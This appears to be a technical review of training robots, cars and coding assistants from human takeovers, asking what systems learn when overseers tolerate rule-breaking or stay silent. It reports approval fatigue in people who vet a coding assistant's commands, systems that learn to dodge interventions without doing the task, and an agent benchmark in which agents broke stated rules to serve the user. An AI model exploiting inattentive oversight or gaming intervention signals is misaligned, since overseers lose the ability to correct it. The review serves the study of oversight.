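# Learning from human takeovers when the overseer tolerates or prefers rule-breaking

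## What can a takeover, a disengagement or an edit tell a learning system?

Developers train many robots, driving systems and coding assistants partly on the moments when a person stepped in. That person, the overseer, watches the system work and can take over, stop it or change its output. Each such act is an intervention, such as a driver grabbing the wheel, an operator pressing a robot's stop button, or a programmer rewriting or rejecting generated code. Engineers call it a disengagement when an automated driving function switches off, whether the driver or the function itself caused it. Silence is the absence of any intervention, and it usually makes up most of the record.

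Suppose a self-driving car under human supervision comes to a stop sign on an empty street, slows to walking pace and rolls through, and the driver does nothing. The log shows no takeover at the junction, so a developer who treats drives without takeovers as good driving will count this one as a success, although the car broke the law. The driver may have approved, not cared, been reading a message or reached for the brake too late, and the log looks the same in each case.

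### From demonstrations to interventions

The policy is the part of the software that picks the next action based on the situation (camera images, speed, position). Today it is usually a neural network. The two classic ways to obtain a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task and training adjusts the policy until its actions match theirs. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries things out and receives a number, the reward, for what it does, and training shifts it toward actions that bring more reward over time. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward. *ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022) describes an earlier system whose reward was the distance a car covered before its supervisor stepped in. It took 30 minutes to learn to keep its lane.

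A policy that learns only by imitating good driving knows only the situations good drivers get into. Its first small error takes the car slightly outside those situations, where there are few demonstrations and another error is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantified this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. With an error probability of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes. If errors did not lead to further errors, the average would be 0.1.

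Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An expert first demonstrates the task and the learner imitates. Then the learner drives, and the expert names the right action for every situation the learner reaches. The developers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain on all of it and repeat. After enough rounds the data covers the situations where the learner ends up, and its mistakes grow in proportion to T instead of T². The guarantee is this strong only where the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

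DAgger is demanding for the person, who must keep naming the right action while the learner has some or all of the control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that people steer badly when the car responds to them late or not at all, and that this makes the training data worse. In their method, the learner drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the learner. In a simulated task of weaving between stationary cars, the learner improved faster and more steadily with this method than with DAgger.

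A large part of the appeal of these signals is that people already produce them in ordinary use. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) points out that they arise whenever someone steers a robot arm toward its goal or takes over from a self-driving system. The signals also come from situations the system itself reached, as DAgger requires, and they seem to need little expert time. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) taught a car from scratch to avoid collisions with a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth.

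That minute doesn't include the time the expert spent watching. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, also count the time it takes to switch control, since the overseer has to drop other work, get to the controls and understand what is going on. If each switch takes L units of time, ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20 units, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. They also note that many of these methods assume a human monitors the system continuously, which matters a good deal when the absence of a takeover is treated as data.

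### Two messages in one takeover

When a driver grabs the wheel and steers round a parked van, the developer learns that the driver objected to what the car was doing and what the driver wanted it to do instead. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) treats demonstration, intervention and evaluation as separate ways for people to teach a machine, but a takeover is an intervention that also evaluates the car's behaviour and demonstrates an alternative.

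An objection does not always come with an alternative. An emergency stop conveys only the objection, as does a programmer's rejection of a generated function without comment, while a rewrite also supplies the alternative. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how little a system can learn from the objection alone. In the paper's simulated lunar landing, the overseer stops the craft when it descends too fast near the ground. A system that learned only to avoid these stops drew no objections, but it kept away from the ground altogether and never landed.

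Pronovost and colleagues write φ(s,a) for the probability that the overseer intervenes when the system takes action a in situation s. Many policies, including useless ones, avoid interventions by keeping φ low throughout. Which of these the system learns depends on the other inputs to training, such as the prior policy, which is the one it had before anyone intervened.

It can even be hard to tell what the overseer objected to. *MILE* (2025), a method for robots, models the overseer as stepping in when they predict that the robot will fail, without seeing the action it would have taken at that moment. The takeover may therefore be a response to something that had not happened yet and might never have happened.

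The overseer's correction is often mediocre, too. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants supervise a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks and scored their corrections against a strong reference policy. The corrections were worse than both that policy and ordinary human demonstrations. Some disagreements between people and the robot also seemed to be between two workable methods, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A developer who treats every correction as the right answer will train the system to copy some habits that have nothing to do with right and wrong.

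The kind of intervention a person chooses also gives some information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues that someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it implies that switching it off was the better response. But none of this identifies a rule. A driver who brakes because the car was about to ignore a stop sign leaves much the same record as one who brakes because the ride was making a passenger queasy.

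### Four causes of silence

Many training methods treat silence as approval. Spencer and colleagues explicitly assume that what the robot is doing is good enough while the expert is not in control. Approval is one cause of silence, as when a driver sees the car wait for a pedestrian and is content.

A driver may also tolerate a rolling stop, knowing it is illegal but not thinking it worth a takeover. Tolerance can be temporary. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced participant gave a robot time to explore by itself and stepped in later because it was navigating inefficiently. A log of the waiting period would look the same as if the participant had been satisfied with the robot.

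There is also plenty of evidence of inattention. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) lent 29 volunteers a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), one group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, by activities such as eating, grooming or using electronics. The groups had only nine or ten people each. But Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, found that in the second half of the month, drivers were more likely to be distracted or drive hands-free with the system on than when driving manually.

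Programmers' attention drifts in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve each of a coding assistant's commands stop looking closely at what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that users accept 97% of these permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session and replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the numbers to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, if clicking "approve" is such weak evidence that a person finds an action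 acceptable, failing to intervene is unlikely to be stronger evidence.

The last cause is that the overseer cannot act in time. The driver sees the car enter the junction and disapproves, but the car is through before they can brake. Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that their method does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. A brief violation poses the same difficulty even when nobody is in danger.

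How a system should interpret silence therefore depends on the person. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, start from dog training. Silence means disapproval from a trainer who gives treats and rarely scolds, but approval from one who only scolds. In their model, μ+ is the probability that a trainer stays silent after a correct action, and μ− is the probability after an incorrect one. If μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, silence is nine times as likely after a mistake as after a correct action, ignoring the trainer's own misjudgements. Swapping the two values makes silence nine times as likely after a correct action.

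Loftin and colleagues studied 227 training sessions with real users. In 125 of them, users rewarded correct actions and mostly ignored mistakes. Users responded to both in 93 sessions and rarely responded at all in three. In only six sessions did users scold mistakes and mostly stay silent about correct actions, so that silence meant approval. The comparison with driving is loose, because these users could praise the learner and a driver supervising a car generally can't. A driver who can only object or do nothing has to follow the pattern of those six sessions or give no feedback.

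Telling people how a learning system will interpret their silence does not necessarily help. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge the moves of a Pac-Man player on video. On average, they were silent 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that silence would mean "no mistake" and the other half that it would mean "could have done better". On one game board, learners averaged 371 points with the "no mistake" judgements and 410 with the "could have done better" judgements, compared with 413 with judgements given under the earlier, open instructions and 354 with no teacher. Order alone is a poor explanation for the lower "no mistake" score, because both groups received their new instructions after the open ones.

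### Strict, tolerant and violation-preferring overseers

A violation is behaviour that breaks a stated rule, such as a traffic law or a project's security policy, whether or not the overseer minds. Overseers differ in which behaviour makes them step in.

| Overseer | On the road | In code | Intervention probability φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Brakes when the car starts to roll through a stop sign | Rejects code that contains a password, because the security policy forbids it | High for the violation, low for following the rule |
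| Tolerant | Notices the car going slightly over the speed limit and lets it | Notices that the assistant skipped a required test and accepts the change | Low for both |
| Violation-preferring | Presses the accelerator when the car holds to the limit | Deletes an access check that the policy requires, because it slows the program down | Higher for following the rule than for breaking it |

The labels describe a person's attitude to one rule in one kind of situation better than their whole character. The same driver may be strict about red lights, tolerant of rolling stops and violation-preferring about speed. A tolerant overseer is also hard to tell from an inattentive one from the log alone. Remedies for inattention, such as a camera that checks where the driver is looking, would not address tolerance. When a violation-preferring overseer does not react to a violation, they may sincerely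 approve of it.

### What the overseer wants, what the rule requires and what is safe

Treating a strict overseer as the good one works only as long as the rule is sound. A person's wishes, the rules and safety can conflict in any pairing. When a driver who is late wants to go 75 mph on an empty road with a limit of 65, the wish conflicts with the rule, though the added danger may be slight. When a cyclist has fallen in the lane and the car can leave enough room only by crossing a solid line, the rule conflicts with safety. When a programmer tells an assistant to free up disk space by deleting old backups that are the only copies of a customer database, the wish conflicts with safety, even though no policy forbids the deletion.

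The formal definitions in this field mostly treat the three as one. Kelly and colleagues define safe states as those the human expert judges to be safe. Parnichkun and colleagues assume that there is a set of acceptable actions and that the supervisor intervenes whenever the system steps outside it. Spencer and colleagues define the "good enough" region as whatever the expert considers good enough. None of these definitions includes traffic law. This omission does no harm when a robot is learning to pick up blocks, because there are hardly any rules apart from what the operator wants, but driving on a public road also involves obligations to people outside the car.

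Conflicts between what a user wants and what the rules allow also appear without intervention data. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on realistic office work with rules set out in written documents. In 87 of a judged sample of 98 violations, the agent had stated the rule in its own reasoning before breaking it. Its most common reason for overriding the rule, given in 83% of cases, was the user's goal.

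Rules can also be wrong, and an overseer who lets the system break a wrong rule gives it useful evidence. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues for learning from human judgements on the grounds that a system that learns can revise its behaviour when people's reactions show that a rule was mistaken, whereas a fixed prohibition cannot take such evidence into account. But a driver who presses the accelerator to exceed a speed limit produces the same data whether the limit is badly chosen or sensible.

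## How do training methods use interventions, and what do they make of silence?

A developer with a record of takeovers and silence still has to decide which moments to copy, which to penalise and which to leave out. If a car rolls through a stop sign while its driver notices and does nothing, some training methods leave those seconds out of the data, while others treat them as acceptable, use them as an example to copy, or reward them as much as a full stop.

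### Copying what the overseer did

The simplest approach is to train only on the corrections, as human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) does (Kelly and colleagues, 2018). Each round adds data only from the moments when the human has control, pairing what the learner observed with what the human did. Retraining then minimises a loss, typically the squared difference between the policy's actions and the human's. In the driving experiment, the dataset started with 10,000 expert actions, and each of five further rounds added at most 2,000 more.

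A tolerated rolling stop happens while g = 0, so it gets no label. The policy probably learned the habit from the initial demonstrations, which stay in the dataset in every later round. If the demonstrators rolled through stop signs, the policy keeps copying them, and no correction counters their example.

Kelly and colleagues also built a warning signal, but it would be unlikely to catch rule-breaking that the overseer tolerates. They trained several networks and used the disagreement between them as a measure of "doubt". They set the danger threshold at the average doubt in the last quarter of the recorded interventions. Doubt is high in situations that the data hardly covers, so it may be very low when a car rolls through a stop sign after training on hundreds of them.

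Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that if training discards everything the learner did on its own, the retrained policy can behave quite differently from the one the human supervised and make new mistakes that no correction covers. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps the human's and the robot's samples in separate datasets, draws equal numbers from both for every training batch, and trains the policy to imitate all of them. A 30-second task with 20 control steps a second gives 600 samples. If 60 come from the human and 540 from the robot, each human sample counts nine times as much as each robot sample.

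This method trains the policy to imitate the rolling stop. Mandlekar and colleagues include the robot's samples to keep the policy close to its previous version, which is sensible and doesn't require judging the samples to be good. But the loss is the same as if someone had judged them good. It even includes the robot's mistakes just before a takeover, though with a lower weight than the correction.

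*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that handles those moments separately. It sorts the data into demonstrations, interventions, the robot's own behaviour, and the stretch just before each intervention. Training maximises the average of w(s,a) · log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s and w is a weight that depends on the class of data. Interventions get a high weight, and Liu and colleagues aim to minimise the influence of the stretch before them. The policy still learns to imitate the robot's other behaviour, on the grounds that a robot left alone "usually performs reasonable behaviors". Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots.

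Newer systems now use Sirius as a baseline. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. A falling intervention rate is a reasonable measure of progress when the overseer objects to everything that matters. With a tolerant overseer, the rate could fall while the robot keeps breaking the same rule.

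### Marking uninterrupted behaviour as good enough

Expert Intervention Learning doesn't ask the policy to copy what the overseer let pass. It learns a cost Q(s,a) for each action in each situation, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Spencer and colleagues turn each drive into three kinds of constraint:

- Actions from the early part of a stretch without intervention must cost no more than a threshold B. If they cost more, the loss is max(0, Q − B).
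- Actions from the last part before a takeover must cost more than B. If they cost less, the loss is max(0, B − Q). The developer chooses how long this last part is.
- During the takeover, the expert's action must cost less than every other action in the same situation.

Suppose B = 0 and the network currently gives the rolling stop a cost of 0.4. Because the driver did not intervene, the loss is 0.4, and training lowers the cost until it reaches zero. The method therefore treats the rolling stop as "good enough", which is weaker than making it a target. Nothing in that drive sets a cost for a full stop, because the car did not make one, so whether the policy would prefer a full stop depends on other data and on how the network generalises.

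A reviewer of the conference paper by Spencer and colleagues liked the concept but remarked that "good enough" is a fairly high bar in self-driving. The algorithm cannot learn a higher standard than the overseer applies. Later methods, including *MILE*, also try to learn from the moments when the overseer does not intervene.

### Turning interventions into rewards

A system that copies the overseer's corrections also learns the bad ones. If a driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore bases its reward only on when the overseer intervenes, giving −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action. The corrections also go into the data, but the method does not assume that they are good.

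Reinforcement learning then extends the penalty to earlier actions. It estimates an action's value as the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, an intervention 100 steps ahead lowers the value of the current action by about 37% of the penalty. A car trained this way can learn to avoid situations that would later require an emergency stop. Luo and colleagues report results two to three times as good, on average, as those of the best DAgger variants they tested.

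The method depends on the overseer being more likely to step in when the system acts badly. Luo and colleagues build this into some of their simulations. A simulated expert compares the robot's action with its own and, if the robot's is worse by more than a set margin, intervenes with a probability such as 0.95. For a driver who doesn't mind rolling stops, a rolling stop is never worse than a full stop by that margin, so it draws no intervention and gets a reward of 0, the highest possible. A full stop also gets 0 if the driver accepts it, so the reward gives the policy no reason to prefer either.

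Other designs add a reward for the task itself, so silence may no longer be neutral. Parnichkun and colleagues let the system collect a task reward, such as one for speed, until the supervisor intervenes. With a reward for speed, a car that rolls through the junction earns more than one that stops briefly, as long as the driver doesn't intervene. The reward for causing an intervention has to be lower than any total the system could collect by continuing. If the lowest task reward is −1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the intervention reward has to be below −100.

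Parnichkun and colleagues also describe how a careless design can teach a system to provoke its overseer into taking over. Early in training, the supervisor drives much better than the system and so earns much more reward. If the value estimate continues through the takeover, the bad action that caused the takeover gets credit for part of that reward. They prevent this by ending the calculation at the moment of intervention.

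HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a common starting point in current robotics. As Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++*, it stores the human's corrections in two memories, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's ongoing experience. Training draws on both, so the corrections come up more often than they otherwise would. The robot is judged only by the task reward, with no separate penalty for an intervention and no approval inferred from silence. A robot that has to insert a USB plug gets full reward once the plug is in, even if it dragged the cable through an area that the workshop's rules prohibit. The operator could have objected, but one who tolerates the violation leaves the reward unchanged.

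Lin and colleagues kept HIL-SERL's learning algorithm unchanged and automated most of the human's part. A learned controller switches between the policy and two automated helpers. Over five tasks on a real robot arm, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also means that a person's objections rarely enter the training, so a rule that the task reward leaves out has even fewer chances to influence what the policy learns.

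### Turning takeovers into preferences

A takeover shows both that the human objected to the agent's action and what the human did instead, so a developer can also treat it as a preference between the two actions. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give high values to the actions the human demonstrated and low values to those the human overrode. The learning algorithm then spreads these values to the rest of the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used the idea to train a driving policy on a real vehicle, with a value of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the one it replaced. An unlabelled action gets the value of the next step multiplied by the discount factor γ.

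The rolling stop has no label here, but it still acquires a value. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the car is ten steps away from a situation where the human's recorded action is worth 1. If we ignore a term that rewards varied behaviour, the rolling stop is worth about 0.90. A full stop that takes 30 steps longer is worth about 0.67. In this example, discounting alone favours the illegal rolling stop, although nobody expressed a preference between the two.

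Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, train on explicit comparisons between the human's action and the car's. The screen shows the human where the car is heading, and the human takes over if the predicted path ends in a failure such as a crash or leaving the road. They assume that the human would also prefer the correction in the next L situations along that path, and they add one comparison for each. The loss for a comparison is −log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s)), where a⁺ is the human's action, a⁻ is the car's, β is a scaling constant and σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. With β = 1, a policy that gives the human's action a probability of 0.2 and the car's action a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 1.39. The loss is 0.69 when the two actions are equally likely.

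L should be large enough to cover risky situations further ahead, but small enough that the correction still fits where it is applied. The policy learns from the comparisons and also imitates the human's corrections directly. When the human stays silent, the method creates no comparison, so the rolling stop gets no label.

| Method | What a takeover adds to training | What a tolerated rolling stop receives |
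|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues | Human actions to copy | No label |
| Intervention Weighted Regression, Mandlekar and colleagues | Human actions to copy, with extra weight | A target to imitate |
| Sirius, Liu and colleagues | Human actions to copy, with extra weight, and a low weight for the moments before | A target to imitate |
| Expert Intervention Learning, Spencer and colleagues | Human actions to prefer, and a "bad" label for the moments before | "Good enough" |
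| RLIF, Luo and colleagues | A reward of −1 for the action just before | Zero penalty |
| HIL-SERL, as Lin and colleagues describe it | Human actions in both memories | No label, only the task reward |
| Proxy Value Propagation, Peng and colleagues | A high value for the human's action, a low one for the system's | No label, but a value that depends on what follows |
| Predictive Preference Learning, Cai and colleagues | Comparisons between the two actions, and human actions to copy | No label |

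Only a few of these methods treat the rolling stop as correct, but none treats it as a fault. If the prior policy already rolls through stop signs, the lack of a label may be enough for it to keep doing so.

The older methods are still used as components and baselines. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares its method for robot arms with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL. The treatment of takeovers has changed most since 2025, because developers now work with logs from ordinary vehicles, where people often step in late or for no good reason.

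### A production pipeline

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrain a driving model that already runs in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The model receives images from seven cameras and data from laser scanners. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, and the car starts to follow the highest-ranked one. Whenever the supervising driver or safety tester takes over, the vehicle saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after.

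Navigation problems, such as missing a turn, account for 35.8% of the raw takeover logs, lane changes for 33.5%, obstacle avoidance for 22.3%, and everything else, including braking and traffic signals, for 8.4%. These shares do not measure how often the cars broke a traffic rule, because they count only faults that made somebody take over. After removing recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the driven path, Ren and colleagues had 11,162 segments, with about four million usable frames.

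Training on takeovers takes three steps. The first produces alternatives to what the car did at a moment shortly before a takeover. The software creates five versions of the driver's correction, shifted earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. It adds the model's own 32 proposals, three random variations of each, and the recorded path, for a total of 134 candidates.

A second network, the scorer, then learns to rate the candidates. For ordinary automated driving and for human driving after a takeover, it learns to favour the candidate closest to what the vehicle actually did. The six seconds before a takeover are treated as negative examples. For these, that objective has a tenth of its usual weight, and an additional loss pushes the score of the recorded path below a kind of average of the alternatives. This loss is ln(1 + eˣ), where x is the recorded path's score minus that average. It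 is 1.31 when the recorded path scores one point above the average and 0.31 when it scores one point below.

In the last step, the driving model trains on the recorded paths, but within the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate path replaces the recorded one if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This happened for about 34% of the targets in that window. Outside it, the model imitates what the vehicle did, whoever was in control.

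Suppose the car rolls through a stop sign, the driver lets it, and 20 seconds later the driver takes over because the car is about to miss a right turn. The rolling stop falls within the 30 saved seconds but outside the six negative ones, so the model is trained to imitate it. If the driver had taken over for the turn only four seconds after the rolling stop, the stop would have counted as negative, even though the takeover had nothing to do with it. If no takeover happens nearby, the vehicle saves no segment and the model's existing behaviour stays the same. The model is also trained to imitate what the driver does after taking over, so if the driver rolls through the next stop sign, that becomes another example.

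Ren and colleagues tested the result on scenes they reconstructed from takeover logs kept out of training. The simulated car made its own decisions while the other traffic repeated its recorded movements. The deployed model succeeded in 70.87% of 587 valid cases. Imitating the takeover recordings directly raised this to 75.30%, and the full method reached 81.60%. Direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in and when the car had to pass an obstacle despite oncoming traffic. The full method did better than the deployed model in all five types of scene. In one case where a pedestrian entered the car's path, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the model trained with the full method braked earlier, at about 3.8 m/s², and almost stopped.

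These are real gains in avoiding collisions, but the test would be a poor way to find tolerated violations. The success checks that Ren and colleagues name cover valid output and collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs, but not traffic rules. The scenes also come from takeover logs, so the test leaves out places where the car broke a rule and nobody reacted.

One of their comparisons suggests a practical reason for a developer to trust silence and leave uninterrupted driving alone. When they dropped both the six-second limit and the 0.1 margin, so that any higher-scoring candidate could replace the recorded path during automated driving, the success rate fell from 81.39% to 79.36%. Because they changed both settings at once, the drop can't be attributed to the time limit alone.

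### Finding the mistake behind a late takeover

The six-second window is a guess about which part of the drive was at fault. Much of it may be good driving if the driver reacts quickly, and the mistake may lie outside it if the driver hesitates. This is the blame-assignment problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives a simple example in which a robot drifts off its path and the expert takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

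To measure the effect of delay alone, they trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size. The average score was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. An artificial expert supplied the takeovers, because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control.

In Zhu and colleagues' driving simulations, human supervisors sometimes delayed taking over without being told to, either because they did not react in time or because they saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the car would recover. Labeling silence "good enough" seriously hurt performance here. Expert Intervention Learning had a fairly cautious setting that counted only situations more than 30 steps before a takeover as good, but on a simulated four-lane highway its policy still ended every run early by crashing or leaving the road. HG-DAgger, which ignores silence, did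 so in 85% of runs. Zhu and colleagues explain that late takeovers left bad situations among those marked good, so the learned costs were far too optimistic.

In Learning from Delayed Interventions, the expert rates how late each takeover was. A 1 means the car had made a minor mistake, 2 a significant one, 3 that it was about to crash, and 4 that the takeover came too late. The method then learns costs by comparing short stretches of driving. A stretch that triggered a takeover at a given rating must have a higher total cost than a stretch without one at the same or a lower rating. If the learned totals are 3 and 1, the model puts the probability that the first stretch is worse at e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. With many such comparisons, the model can identify which actions carry the cost instead of penalizing the whole window. The policy then learns to copy the expert where the expert drove and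 to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

On the highway, only 34% of runs ended early. With coarse ratings that the experimenters had set in advance, 58% ended early, still fewer than with the alternatives. The advantage was smaller at a simulated intersection, where 40% of runs ended early compared with 45% for HG-DAgger, and both methods completed about half of their left turns. The highway result also depended on more than 2,200 interventions, and few drivers would want to rate that many.

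The method treats silence more carefully than Expert Intervention Learning does. It takes a stretch without a takeover to mean that the total cost stayed below what the overseer would tolerate at that moment, which can be a lot if the overseer was distracted. But that cost reflects the overseer's own standards. A rolling stop has a cost close to zero for an attentive driver who sees nothing wrong with it, and honest ratings of every takeover would not change that.

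*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TakeVLA, a method for training a driving model that first writes a short statement of what to do and why, and then plans a path. After a takeover, the model learns from the expert's driving for 2.5 seconds. For the second before the takeover, nobody knows how the expert would have driven, so the method switches off the loss on the driving action and trains only the statement, which the driving is then supposed to follow. If a predicted collision caused the takeover, the statement for that second becomes a warning to stop now. In a further stage, the model tries alternatives in reconstructed scenes, with a reward that falls with distance from the expert's path and drops by 30 for each moment of collision.

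The warnings raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds in the first round of training. After three rounds of the full method, the car completed 73.73% of test routes on time and without a violation, up from 64.84%. This test includes traffic rules, and on routes about traffic signs the share rose from 78.42% to 85.48%. Part of that gain may reflect fewer collisions, since any violation, including a collision, fails a route.

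The expert in these experiments was a program with complete knowledge of the simulated world. It took over only when the car failed to slow down behind another vehicle, was less than a second from a collision, or was stuck in traffic. Running a red light on an empty road therefore did not trigger a takeover. Any improvement in obeying signs had to come indirectly, for instance from copying an expert program that obeys them.

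Developers can therefore work on both late and needless takeovers. For needless ones, Ren and colleagues keep the model's own plans among the candidates, so the scorer can rank the car's plan above the driver's correction. When the overseer doesn't take over, these methods have no correction to move earlier and no delay to rate. Zhu and colleagues have one source of information that needs no overseer, because they also ran the car unsupervised and automatically gave every crash a rating of 4. A rolling stop on an empty street ends without a crash, so it would be labeled negative only if someone had built a detector for it.

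## What does a system learn when its overseer allows violations or wants them?

A rolling stop that draws no takeover often leaves no label in the training data. What the trained car does at the next stop sign then depends on the training method's default for cases the overseer's reactions don't decide. Pronovost and colleagues worked out what happens in such cases for systems that learn only by avoiding interventions. Their examples are simulated landers and runners, but the mathematics also applies to traffic rules.

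### Many policies draw equally few interventions

Suppose a car at a stop sign can stop fully, roll through slowly or drive through without slowing. A policy gives each option a probability, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so every policy is a point in a triangle. The corners are "always stop", "always roll" and "always drive through". The chance of an intervention at any point is a weighted average of the chances at the corners, so it is lowest at a corner, or along a whole edge if two corners tie for the lowest chance.

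With a strict overseer, only the "always stop" corner is lowest. If the overseer is tolerant and objects only to driving straight through, the entire edge between stopping and rolling is lowest, because no mixture of the two leads to an intervention.

The same holds for long tasks, with many more dimensions. In place of the three probabilities, Pronovost and colleagues use d(s,a), which measures how often the system takes action a in situation s, with later moments counting for less. The expected number of interventions, up to a constant factor, is then

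I(d) = Σ d(s,a) · φ(s,a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of situation and action. This is linear in d, so if the car spends twice as much time on some action, that action contributes twice as many interventions. The values of d that a car can actually achieve form a polytope, which is a body with flat sides, like a triangle or a cube. The policies with the fewest interventions fill one of its faces, which can be a corner, an edge, a flat side or the equivalent in more dimensions.

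If it is possible to avoid interventions altogether, this face contains every policy that never takes an action that draws an intervention or leads to a situation where no policy can guarantee avoiding one. Interventions rule out actions but do not rank the rest. If φ is zero for a violation, and the violation does not lead to anything the overseer objects to, the signal does not rule it out.

A cleverer algorithm could not be relied on to pick the lawful policy from the face. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whichever policy an algorithm selects, another policy on the face would serve some goal better. They also show that the choice hardly matters when all the remaining policies are about equally good for the true goal. That may be the case if the goal is a comfortable ride, but not if it includes obeying stop signs. The information about the law has to come from something other than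 the tolerant overseer's choice not to take over.

RLIF penalises only the action before an intervention. Its theory, from Luo and colleagues, assumes that the expert's own way of acting would draw no intervention. A driver who habitually rolls through stop signs fits that assumption, and rolling then counts as optimal.

### What breaks the tie

Training ends with one policy, so something else must determine which policy on the face that is. In the version of RLIF that Pronovost and colleagues tested, the learning algorithm adds a bonus for entropy, meaning varied behaviour. Once interventions have ruled out the bad actions, this is the same as training with a reward of zero plus the bonus, so the system is rewarded only for varied behaviour.

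The paper's own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), favours the prior policy instead. It minimises expected interventions plus a small weight ω times a measure of how far the new policy departs from the prior. As ω approaches zero, RIFT selects the policy closest to the prior among those that minimise expected interventions. This is equivalent to giving each action those policies can take a reward of log π₀(a|s), where π₀(a|s) is the prior's probability of taking that action. If the prior gives every action the same probability, these rewards are all equal and RIFT becomes RLIF.

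RLIF produced the lunar lander that avoided emergency stops by staying away from the ground. A lander trained with RIFT under the same overseer learned to land. In a simulated running task, the agent trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while the agent trained with RIFT ran faster.

Most of these simulated overseers allowed a set margin of error, as in the original RLIF tests. Pronovost and colleagues varied this margin to make the overseers more or less lenient. For the lander, they used margins of 1, 3 and 5, and 5 gave the weakest signal. RIFT beat RLIF throughout, and the gap was widest when the overseer was lenient and the prior was good.

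They also delayed the interventions or removed them at random:

| Intervention signal | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Nothing missed | 66% | 99% |
| Overseer misses 80% of the moments that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Overseer misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |

Whether a good prior can make up for an overseer's silence, as it does in the last two rows, depends on the kind of silence. An overseer who misses 99% of bad moments at random still reacts to the other 1%, so φ shrinks for every bad action without reaching zero. The face stays the same, and the system needs more data or a smaller ω to find it. A tolerant overseer never reacts to some violations. For those, φ is exactly zero, so the face is larger, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

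RIFT also did worse when the overseer stepped in for no reason. When even successful runs had a 99% chance of a needless stop, RIFT succeeded in 61% of runs and RLIF in 59%. Each needless stop ends the run, so the system gets no data on what would have happened next.

### The prior supplies skills and habits

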